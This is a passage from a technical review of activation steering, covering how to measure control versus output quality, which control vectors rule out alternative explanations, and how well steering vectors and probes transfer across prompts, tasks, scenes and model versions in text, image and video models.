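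Comparing methods at equal control also matters for summaries. Braun and colleagues combined the steering vector with a written instruction to be more positive or more negative. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the combination reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At equal strength, the combination damaged summaries more than the vector alone, but at moderate strengths it gave the best balance between control and quality.

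They also tried skipping tokens whose activations already showed enough of the property. This reduced both the damage and the control compared with steering every token at a strength of 1. Lowering the strength would do the same, so the comparison doesn't show that skipping tokens is better.

Measures of control can give high scores to broken text. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) describe an art installation in which a small Llama model writes an endless sea story based on Joseph Conrad's novella. They steered the model between calm and storm using an artist's ratings of the original paragraphs, and scored how stormy each passage was with a linear probe. The probe could give a degenerate passage the top score, so they had a language model rate coherence separately when they chose steering layers and strengths.

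With one steered passage at each step, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the intended storminess. Generating several passages at different settings and keeping the best match raised this to 0.96. A judge classed 65% of the single passages and 58% of the best matches as degenerate, but it also classed 50% of the passages written without steering as degenerate. Steering therefore increased the degenerate rate by 15 and 8 percentage points.

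The probe-based correlation of 0.96 is partly circular, since Wei and colleagues used the same probe to choose the passages and score them. The artist's own ratings of shuffled passages gave a correlation of 0.88, which is good independent support. When Wei and colleagues also rejected passages that a second probe flagged as degenerate, the probe-based correlation fell to 0.79. Some of the apparent control may have come from degenerate text, because the first probe sometimes scored a wandering story as calm. But rejecting passages also leaves fewer to choose from, which would lower the correlation by itself.

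### Naturalness in images and video

For images, fidelity means each picture looks like a plausible example of its subject, and diversity means different starting noise produces different pictures. Artefacts are visible faults. In video they can spoil the whole clip, as Kneifl and colleagues saw when they applied a shared vector too strongly.

FID, a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It worsens if the images look wrong and also if they all look alike, so a poor score can mean low fidelity, low diversity or both. If the real images all show the target class, FID also improves when steering produces that class more often, so it partly measures control. Recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover, is a more direct measure of diversity.

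*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) gives an example of lost diversity. Wang, Belkin and Wang steered an image model towards the kuvasz, a large white dog, with two directions. One was the average activation on kuvasz images minus the average on all images. The other came from a recursive feature machine, the method used in the 512-concept experiment on language models.

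| Direction | Images recognised as a kuvasz | Poses |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 6.2% | Many similar dogs standing in profile |
| Recursive feature machine | 30.5% | More varied |

The difference in means gave less control and less variety, so a trade-off between control and naturalness can't explain its weaker steering. The evidence is limited to one breed, one result for each direction and a visual impression of the poses. A different steering strength might have improved the results for the difference in means.

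The direction that produced the repeated pose was a per-position field, so averaging over positions doesn't explain the repetition. Wang and colleagues flattened the activations of the whole grid into one long list before taking the difference. A per-position field can preserve where the head and legs usually appear in the training photographs, so it may encode a common pose along with the breed. But the recursive feature machine also produced a field, so using separate vectors for each position can't be the whole explanation.

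Shared vectors can reduce diversity too. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* measured two side effects of vectors that imitate a model trained to raise PickScore. Colour energy is the sum of the variances of an image's two colour channels. Within-prompt diversity is the average difference between the features of images made from one prompt with different starting noise. The table gives both as percentages of the original model's values.

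| Measure | Reinforcement-trained model | Original model with shared vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour energy | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| Within-prompt diversity | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Colour energy, after training with fewer constraints | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Within-prompt diversity, after training with fewer constraints | 45.6% | 45.7% |

Colour and diversity both fell by about half or more, but they fell almost exactly as much under the training that the shared vectors imitated. The vectors also nearly matched that training on control, recovering over 90% of its gain in PickScore. The loss therefore came from the trained model, whose output the vectors learned to copy, and not from using one vector at every position. The main results all use a strength of 1, so they don't show how much colour and diversity a lower strength would have kept.

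Because training changed the colours so much, the higher scores might have come from colour alone. To test this, the researchers adjusted the colours and tones of the original model's images to resemble those of the trained model's images. The adjustment recovered only 8% of the gain in PickScore.

Human ratings can miss a loss of diversity. When 25 people compared single images, they preferred the steered model's image to the original model's 64% of the time (counting ties as half). Someone who sees only one image from each model can't tell that the steered model would generate nearly the same image again.

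### Reversed, random and misplaced vectors

A change in the output doesn't prove that the vector carries the intended concept. Four controls help to rule out other explanations:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The vector reversed | Whether the effect depends on which way the vector points |
| A random vector of equal length | Whether any push of this size would do the same |
| A vector for a related but wrong concept | Whether the effect is specific to the concept |
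| The right vector at the wrong positions | Whether the choice of positions matters |

A reversed vector should reduce the concept, but only if the unsteered text contains it. Braun and colleagues found no measurable change when they steered summaries away from toxicity, because the unsteered summaries contained almost none. That result does not show whether the vector points in the right direction.

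A control that applies the vector at the wrong positions needs its own range of strengths, because the strength limits may differ between positions. For example, a vector that works at a strength of 4 on all of Gemma's prompt tokens might do nothing at the last prompt token because 4 is very weak there. For a per-position field, one could shuffle the vectors among the positions, which keeps their directions and lengths but breaks the match between each vector and its position.

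Random vectors are the most common control, but they can be too easy to beat. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show this with function vectors, which represent a task such as translation. They built each vector by giving a model prompts with ten worked examples of the task, recording the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token, and averaging them over 45 prompts. They then added the vector once, at the last token of a prompt whose examples had wrong answers.

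Control strength was measured by how much each vector raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 means the vector produced the same gain as replacing the last token's activations, in the chosen layer and every later one, with those from a correct prompt. All the vectors for a given model had the same length.

| Vector added | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
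|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three related directions | Between −0.316 and 0.085, including the random direction | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction | (in the range above) | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the right function vector worked. In Qwen, the three related directions did slightly better than the function vector. If Shih and colleagues had compared Qwen's function vector only with the random direction, it would have looked specific to its task, because its score of 0.544 is about three times the random direction's 0.175.

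However, two of the three related directions are the difference in activations between the correct and incorrect prompts for the same task, taken from either the prompt itself or an average over others. These would be expected to help, so they aren't really wrong directions. The evidence against specificity comes from the third, the function vector for another task, which also worked in Qwen. The two models also performed different tasks, chosen because steering worked well on them, so the contrast may come from the tasks as much as from the models.

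Qwen's steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and incorrect prompts, and Llama's was 26 times as long. Scaled down to that typical length, the vectors scored only 0.007 and 0.017. Comparing lengths this way usefully supplements measures of the output because it shows how far steering moves the activations from any that the task normally produces.

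As another kind of control, Xenos and colleagues planted an unwanted difference in the data and measured how much of it entered the vector. They averaged activations over all the tokens of each prompt and chose about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, so averaging over positions had not removed a difference that ran through the whole text. The vector's overall steering score was 0.306 out of 2, compared with 0.565 for a vector from balanced data. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

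## Testing whether the vector transfers

A vector that controls a model on the prompts it came from may fail on others. New inputs can differ from the original examples in several ways, and each requires different things of the vector. In the table, "fits" means only that someone can add the unchanged vector to the new input, even if it has no useful effect there.

| What changes | Example | Shared vector | Per-position field |
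|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, in the same form | Another question in the same template | Fits | Fits if each position keeps its role |
| The format | An open question instead of multiple choice | Fits | Needs realignment |
| The task | A summary instead of a short answer | Fits | Needs realignment |
| The length or resolution | A clip of 81 frames instead of 33 | Fits | Has no vectors for the extra positions |
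| The layout | A ball that starts in a corner instead of the centre | Fits | Fits, but the vectors land in the wrong places |
| The model | Another version of the same model | Fits if activations have the same length | Also needs the same arrangement of positions |

One could stretch the field to fill the extra positions in a larger picture, as one enlarges an image. A new layout causes an error that is easier to miss, because the code still runs. The field has a vector for every patch, but the vectors meant for the ball are applied to patches that show the floor. To realign the field, one has to find the ball and move the vectors there.

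Transferring a single-position vector also requires a suitable position in the new input, such as the last token, which every prompt has, or the answer letter, which only multiple-choice questions have.

### How to score a transfer

Suppose a politeness vector built on short questions raises a politeness score by 40 points on questions and by 20 points on emails. If a vector built on emails also raises the score by only 20 points on emails, the question vector transferred completely, and its effect is smaller there because emails are harder to steer.

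Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore divided one effect by the other:

relative steerability = (effect in B of the vector built in A) / (effect in B of the vector built in B)

In the example, this gives 20/20 = 1. If the email vector had gained 40 points, the ratio would be 0.5. They scaled the vectors to equal length first, so that a vector couldn't have a larger effect just by being longer. The ratio becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, and they left out cases where even the vector built for the setting had little effect.

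### New questions and new instructions

Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether Contrastive Activation Addition works reliably on individual questions and when the instructions change. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behaviour. They computed each vector from the activations at the answer letter and added it at the last token.

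They measured the gap between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these gaps. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength increases the gap by 2. A negative slope means increasing the strength shifts the scores towards the other answer.

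Even on new questions of the same form, slopes varied widely within every behaviour. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions. Braun and colleagues later found reversals on about a third of questions, which confirmed that the problem wasn't peculiar to one test.

The answer format was part of the cause. The researchers had balanced the data so that the matching answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No where those were the options. Models were still easier to steer when the matching answer was a particular letter or word. That letter differed between behaviours, and was B for one set of questions about corrigibility and A for one about self-awareness. This bias explained much of the variation between questions in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

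Such a bias can reverse a vector's effect on some questions. Suppose that each unit of strength shifts the model by 1 towards the matching answer, whichever letter it has, and by 2 towards the letter B. The slope is 1 + 2 = 3 when the matching answer is B, and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is A. The average slope is 1, but the vector works backwards on half the questions. The slopes would then form two clusters, as Tan and colleagues found for many of the behaviours that were hard to steer. Balanced data should cancel most of the letter difference in the vector, but a small remainder could matter when the direction for the behaviour is itself weak. The model may also respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter it has to choose.

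They then tested whether a vector still worked when the instructions changed. For a set of questions about whether the model believes people are watching it, they added "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite, either in the system message (the standing instructions before a conversation) or at the start of the user's message. They tested vectors built without the added sentence on prompts that included it, and vectors built under one instruction on prompts with the opposite one.

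Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompts changed. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average steerability fell, more so for Qwen. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, but this relationship was weak. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This tendency is still inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

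These prompts changed the instructions but kept the multiple-choice format, including the answer letter and the final token. They are a fair test of whether the vector transfers to new wording, but they provide little evidence about its effect at a different kind of position.

### From short answers to emails and summaries

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tests a larger shift, from one task to another. The researchers built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, emojis or rhyme. They had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without each preference. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses, taken over all response tokens. They chose a layer and strength for each vector using the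 same kind of question, then steered the models with the vectors as they wrote 100 emails and 125 summaries from supplied documents.

Some vectors were weak even before the task changed. In both models, the ten easiest preferences to steer included formal and informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten hardest included rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and the style of a tweet. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for preferences that affect a whole text, while rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. That would fit with averaging over a response, which dilutes features that appear in only a few places. But rhetorical questions and words in capitals are also occasional, and both were easy to steer. Familiarity may matter more, since models often write bullet points and seldom write screenplays.

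Many vectors lost much of their effect on the new tasks. Second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models. The tweet style, however, became considerably stronger. More preferences weakened in summaries than in emails, which the researchers attribute to summaries being impersonal.

Three features of the comparison make the size of the loss hard to judge:

- A different language model judged the emails and summaries, on a different scale, so some of the gap may come from the judge.
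- The researchers picked each layer and strength from trials on five questions, then reported scores in that same setting. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate it, so part of the later drop would have happened on new questions too.
- They built no vectors from emails or summaries, so there is no denominator for a relative score. A header may simply be hard to force into an email.

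The comparison between emails and summaries is even weaker evidence about transfer. The benchmark assigns different preferences to the two tasks, so the summary vectors may have done worse because rhyme and onomatopoeia are difficult in any task. No one tested an email vector on summaries or a summary vector on emails.

### Language vectors on other tasks

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* includes vectors built for the new task. The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B and three tests: school maths problems, shorter arithmetic stories, and inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They built language vectors on each test and used them on the other two. A test's unsteered score varies slightly in the table because each pair of tests has its own set of shared languages.

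| Vector from | Used on | No steering | Vector from the same test | Transferred vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Inference | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Inference | Maths | 73.6% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| Maths | Arithmetic | 75.2% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| Arithmetic | Maths | 71.7% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| Arithmetic | Inference | 75.2% | 75.9% | 74.0% |
| Inference | Arithmetic | 76.1% | 77.6% | 75.8% |

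The vectors transferred fully between maths and inference. In the other four directions, they kept little or none of the gain, and in two of those directions accuracy fell below the unsteered model's. Similarity between tasks doesn't explain the pattern, since the vectors transferred poorly between the two tests that involve arithmetic. The researchers reused the layers and strengths they had chosen for the ordinary vectors, so some failures may come from a poorly matched strength.

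The success on inference is weak evidence that the vector transfers, because random vectors did almost as well as the proper language vectors on that test. Across all 14 languages, random vectors raised this model's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.3%, and the language vectors raised it to 75.5%. The transfer from inference to maths is more convincing. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points, or about 20 more correct answers out of 588, which is three more than the maths test's own vectors added.

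Vectors were moderately less effective when they came from different data for the same task. Vectors from the maths test's own collection of problems raised accuracy on the test from 63.5% to 67.9%. Vectors from a separate collection of maths problems raised it to 65.9%, a little over half that gain.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B on the maths test with vectors from other languages. Average accuracy was 65.9% with the right language's vector, 63.6% with the most similar other language's, 62.1% with the least similar's, and 62.4% with random vectors. The choice of language therefore matters, but a similar language's vector can partly replace the right one. For example, Catalan's vector raised accuracy on Galician from 64.3% to 71.4%, close to the 73.8% reached with Galician's own vector.

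None of these text experiments compared extraction positions when testing transfer. Tan and colleagues always read activations at the answer letter, and Subbiah and colleagues always averaged over the response. The language study compared averaging with the last token, but only with vectors built and tested on the same maths benchmark. Averaging might improve transfer by cancelling the peculiarities of one position, but it might also worsen it by picking up the topic and style of the original texts. The published results don't show whether averaging helps or hurts transfer overall.

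### Reading motion in a new scene

The best evidence on position and transfer comes from probes on video models. Kneifl and colleagues trained probes in one simulated scene and tested them in another that differed in one way. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, or the overhead camera with an oblique side view. In the collision scene, they increased the number of balls from two to five. As in the original scenes, they compared averages over a disk around each object with averages over all patches.

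Even the disk probes had a low median score when applied unchanged, 0.16 where 1 is perfect, but their predictions still correlated with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.896. The median correlation was 0.327 for the averages over all patches.

A probe's predictions can correlate strongly with the true values and still score very badly if they are off by a constant or have the wrong scale. Suppose the true speeds in three clips are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 10, 12 and 14. The correlation is perfect, but the score is −150 because the errors are much larger than the differences between clips. Halving each prediction and then subtracting 4 gives the true speeds.

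Kneifl and colleagues made this kind of correction with ten clips from the new scene. The recalibrated prediction is

a(w·h) + b

where w is the probe's original weight vector, h is the averaged activation, and only a and b are new. The direction in activation space stays the same, so a good recalibrated score means that the direction still tracks the quantity.

The table gives the median recalibrated score over the quantities tested, first for the disk and then for all patches.

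| What changed | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball to can | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Wooden floor to checkerboard | 0.88 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.03 / −0.03 |
| Overhead view to side view | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.05 / −0.13 |
| Two balls to five | 0.93 / −0.01 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.32 / −0.07 |

Replacing the ball with a can had little effect on the overall averages, because nearly every patch still showed the same floor. Replacing the floor ruined them, but in Wan and CogVideoX it hardly affected the disk. A constant difference between floors can't fully explain this, since b would absorb it. Either the new floor also changes the average differently from clip to clip, or the original probe relied on signs of motion in the old floor that the new one lacks.

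The low five-ball scores are weaker evidence of poor transfer than they appear, because one average over the whole clip can't give separate directions for five balls. Even new probes trained on five-ball clips had median scores below zero when they read all patches. Excluding the change to five balls, the median correlations are about 0.83 for the disk and 0.51 for all patches. The disk's advantage is still large, but smaller than in the headline figures.

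Open-Sora's disk probes worked well in the original scenes, with a median score of 0.84, but transferred poorly almost everywhere. A high score in one scene therefore does not guarantee a high score in another, even when the probe reads the right patches.

### The field has steered only one layout

All of these transfer tests concern reading, and a direction that still tracks motion in a new scene may not control it there.

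Kneifl and colleagues didn't use their per-position field to steer any of the changed scenes. Every steered clip showed a purple ball on a wooden floor, seen from above as in the simulated clips used to compute the field. The field still worked despite some differences between the simulated and steered clips. The simulated balls had various colours, rolled at constant speed and never left the frame, while the prompt for the steered clips asked for a ball that accelerates until it rolls out of view. But the simulated balls all started near the centre, and no experiment placed the steered ball in a corner or showed it from the side.

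Disk probes may provide a better steering vector for new layouts. In the reading tests, the disk probes for left–right direction in Wan and CogVideoX scored at least 0.91 after recalibration in all four changed scenes. A researcher could take the vector from such a probe and add it only to the patches around the ball in the new scene. Steering would not use the constant b, but a change in scale might require a different strength.

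The Open-Sora results are also a reason for caution, because the field turned the ball in 31% of clips but the left–right disk probe scored between −0.03 and 0.49 in the new scenes. Successfully steering one layout evidently doesn't require a direction that transfers to others.

### Higher resolutions and longer clips

In direct steering tests, shared vectors have worked on images larger than those used to fit them. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* fitted its vectors for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images 512 pixels wide, then added them unchanged at 768 and 1,024 pixels. There, the vectors for human preference recovered 92% to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and those for rendering text recovered 93% to 98%. The researchers compared the steered and reinforcement-trained models at the same image size, so a general decline at high resolution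 wouldn't be mistaken for a failure of the vectors.

Doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches, which may change the effect of a shared vector. In the earlier example, a shared shift in the text keys raised patch A's attention to text from 20% to 40%. With four times as many similar image patches, the same shift would raise it from about 6% to about 15%. The shift still multiplies the odds by 2.72, but the change in percentage points is less than half as large. The high recovery suggests that such differences didn't matter much here, perhaps because a larger image weakens the trained model's own use of text in the same way.

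For video, the researchers fitted the vectors for the smaller Wan 2.1 on 33-frame clips and tested them on 81-frame clips, which Wan compresses to 9 and 21 time slices respectively. The 111.9% recovery came from the longer clips. Liu and colleagues had similar success when they doubled the length of their clips.

These vectors also needed few prompts. For rendering text, a fit on 64 prompts, starting from zero, gained as much as one on 10,000. The composition vectors also helped on prompts that the original model rarely got right, recovering 97.7% of the trained model's gain on 146 such prompts. This is good evidence of transfer to new content in the same task. It doesn't show transfer to new skills, because the researchers fitted separate vectors for preference, text and composition.

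None of the larger images or longer clips tested whether a shared vector can control one object's motion.

### From one version of a model to another

*SHIFT* moved a per-position field between two versions of FLUX.1. The fast version, schnell, is distilled, meaning it was trained to produce an image in far fewer steps. In these tests, schnell used 4 steps and dev, the slower version, used 28. The researchers built a field for suppressing nudity from each version's activations and tried both on dev.

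| Field used on FLUX.1 dev | Detections of nudity |
|---|---|
| None | 605 |
| Built from dev | 152 |
| Built from schnell | 156 |

The field taken from schnell achieved 99% of the reduction in dev. It needed no realignment because it acts on the text tokens, and both versions have the same text positions. Its vectors came from a single denoising step in schnell but worked through all 28 steps in dev.

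The two versions are closely related, so this success gives little reason to expect a vector to transfer between unrelated models. Two models can have activations of equal length and still use different directions for the same concept. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But they built a new vector for each model, so the correlation doesn't show whether one model's vector would work in the other.

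### A plan that changes one thing at a time

The missing experiments are not complicated. A good test would build all the vectors from the same examples, in the same layer, and choose each one's strength on held-out examples from the original setting. It would then change one property of the input:

| Change | Text: steering towards politeness | Video: turning a ball to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New requests in the same template | New ball colours and starting noise |
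| Format | The same requests as questions instead of commands | The same scene in a differently worded prompt |
| Task | Summaries instead of replies | Two balls colliding instead of one rolling |
| Length or size | 200 words of neutral text before the request | A longer clip of the same scene |
| Layout | The request before a supplied document instead of after it | The ball starts in a corner |
| Model | A closely related version | A closely related version |

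For text, one vector would come from the last prompt token and the other from an average over the response. Adding each vector separately at the same tokens would isolate the effect of extraction position, which the existing transfer tests never varied. For video, the comparison would include a shared vector, a regional vector and a per-position field.

Each condition needs four measurements:

1. The result without steering.
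2. The transferred vector at its original strength.
3. The transferred vector at a strength chosen again for the new condition, on separate examples. If this restores the effect, the direction transferred and only the strength was wrong.
4. A vector built for the new condition, with its own choice of strength. This gives the denominator for relative steerability.

Random vectors should go through the same procedure for choosing strength, and the test should score quality along with control. It also needs enough examples. With 52 clips, a success rate of 45% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. With 200 clips, the uncertainty is about 7 points.

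For the ball in the corner, the test should apply the field both unchanged and with its vectors moved along a new path planned in advance. If only the moved field works, the vectors can still change the ball but have to be placed where it is. If neither works but a field built for the corner does, the vectors depend on the original scene, and better tracking won't make them transfer.
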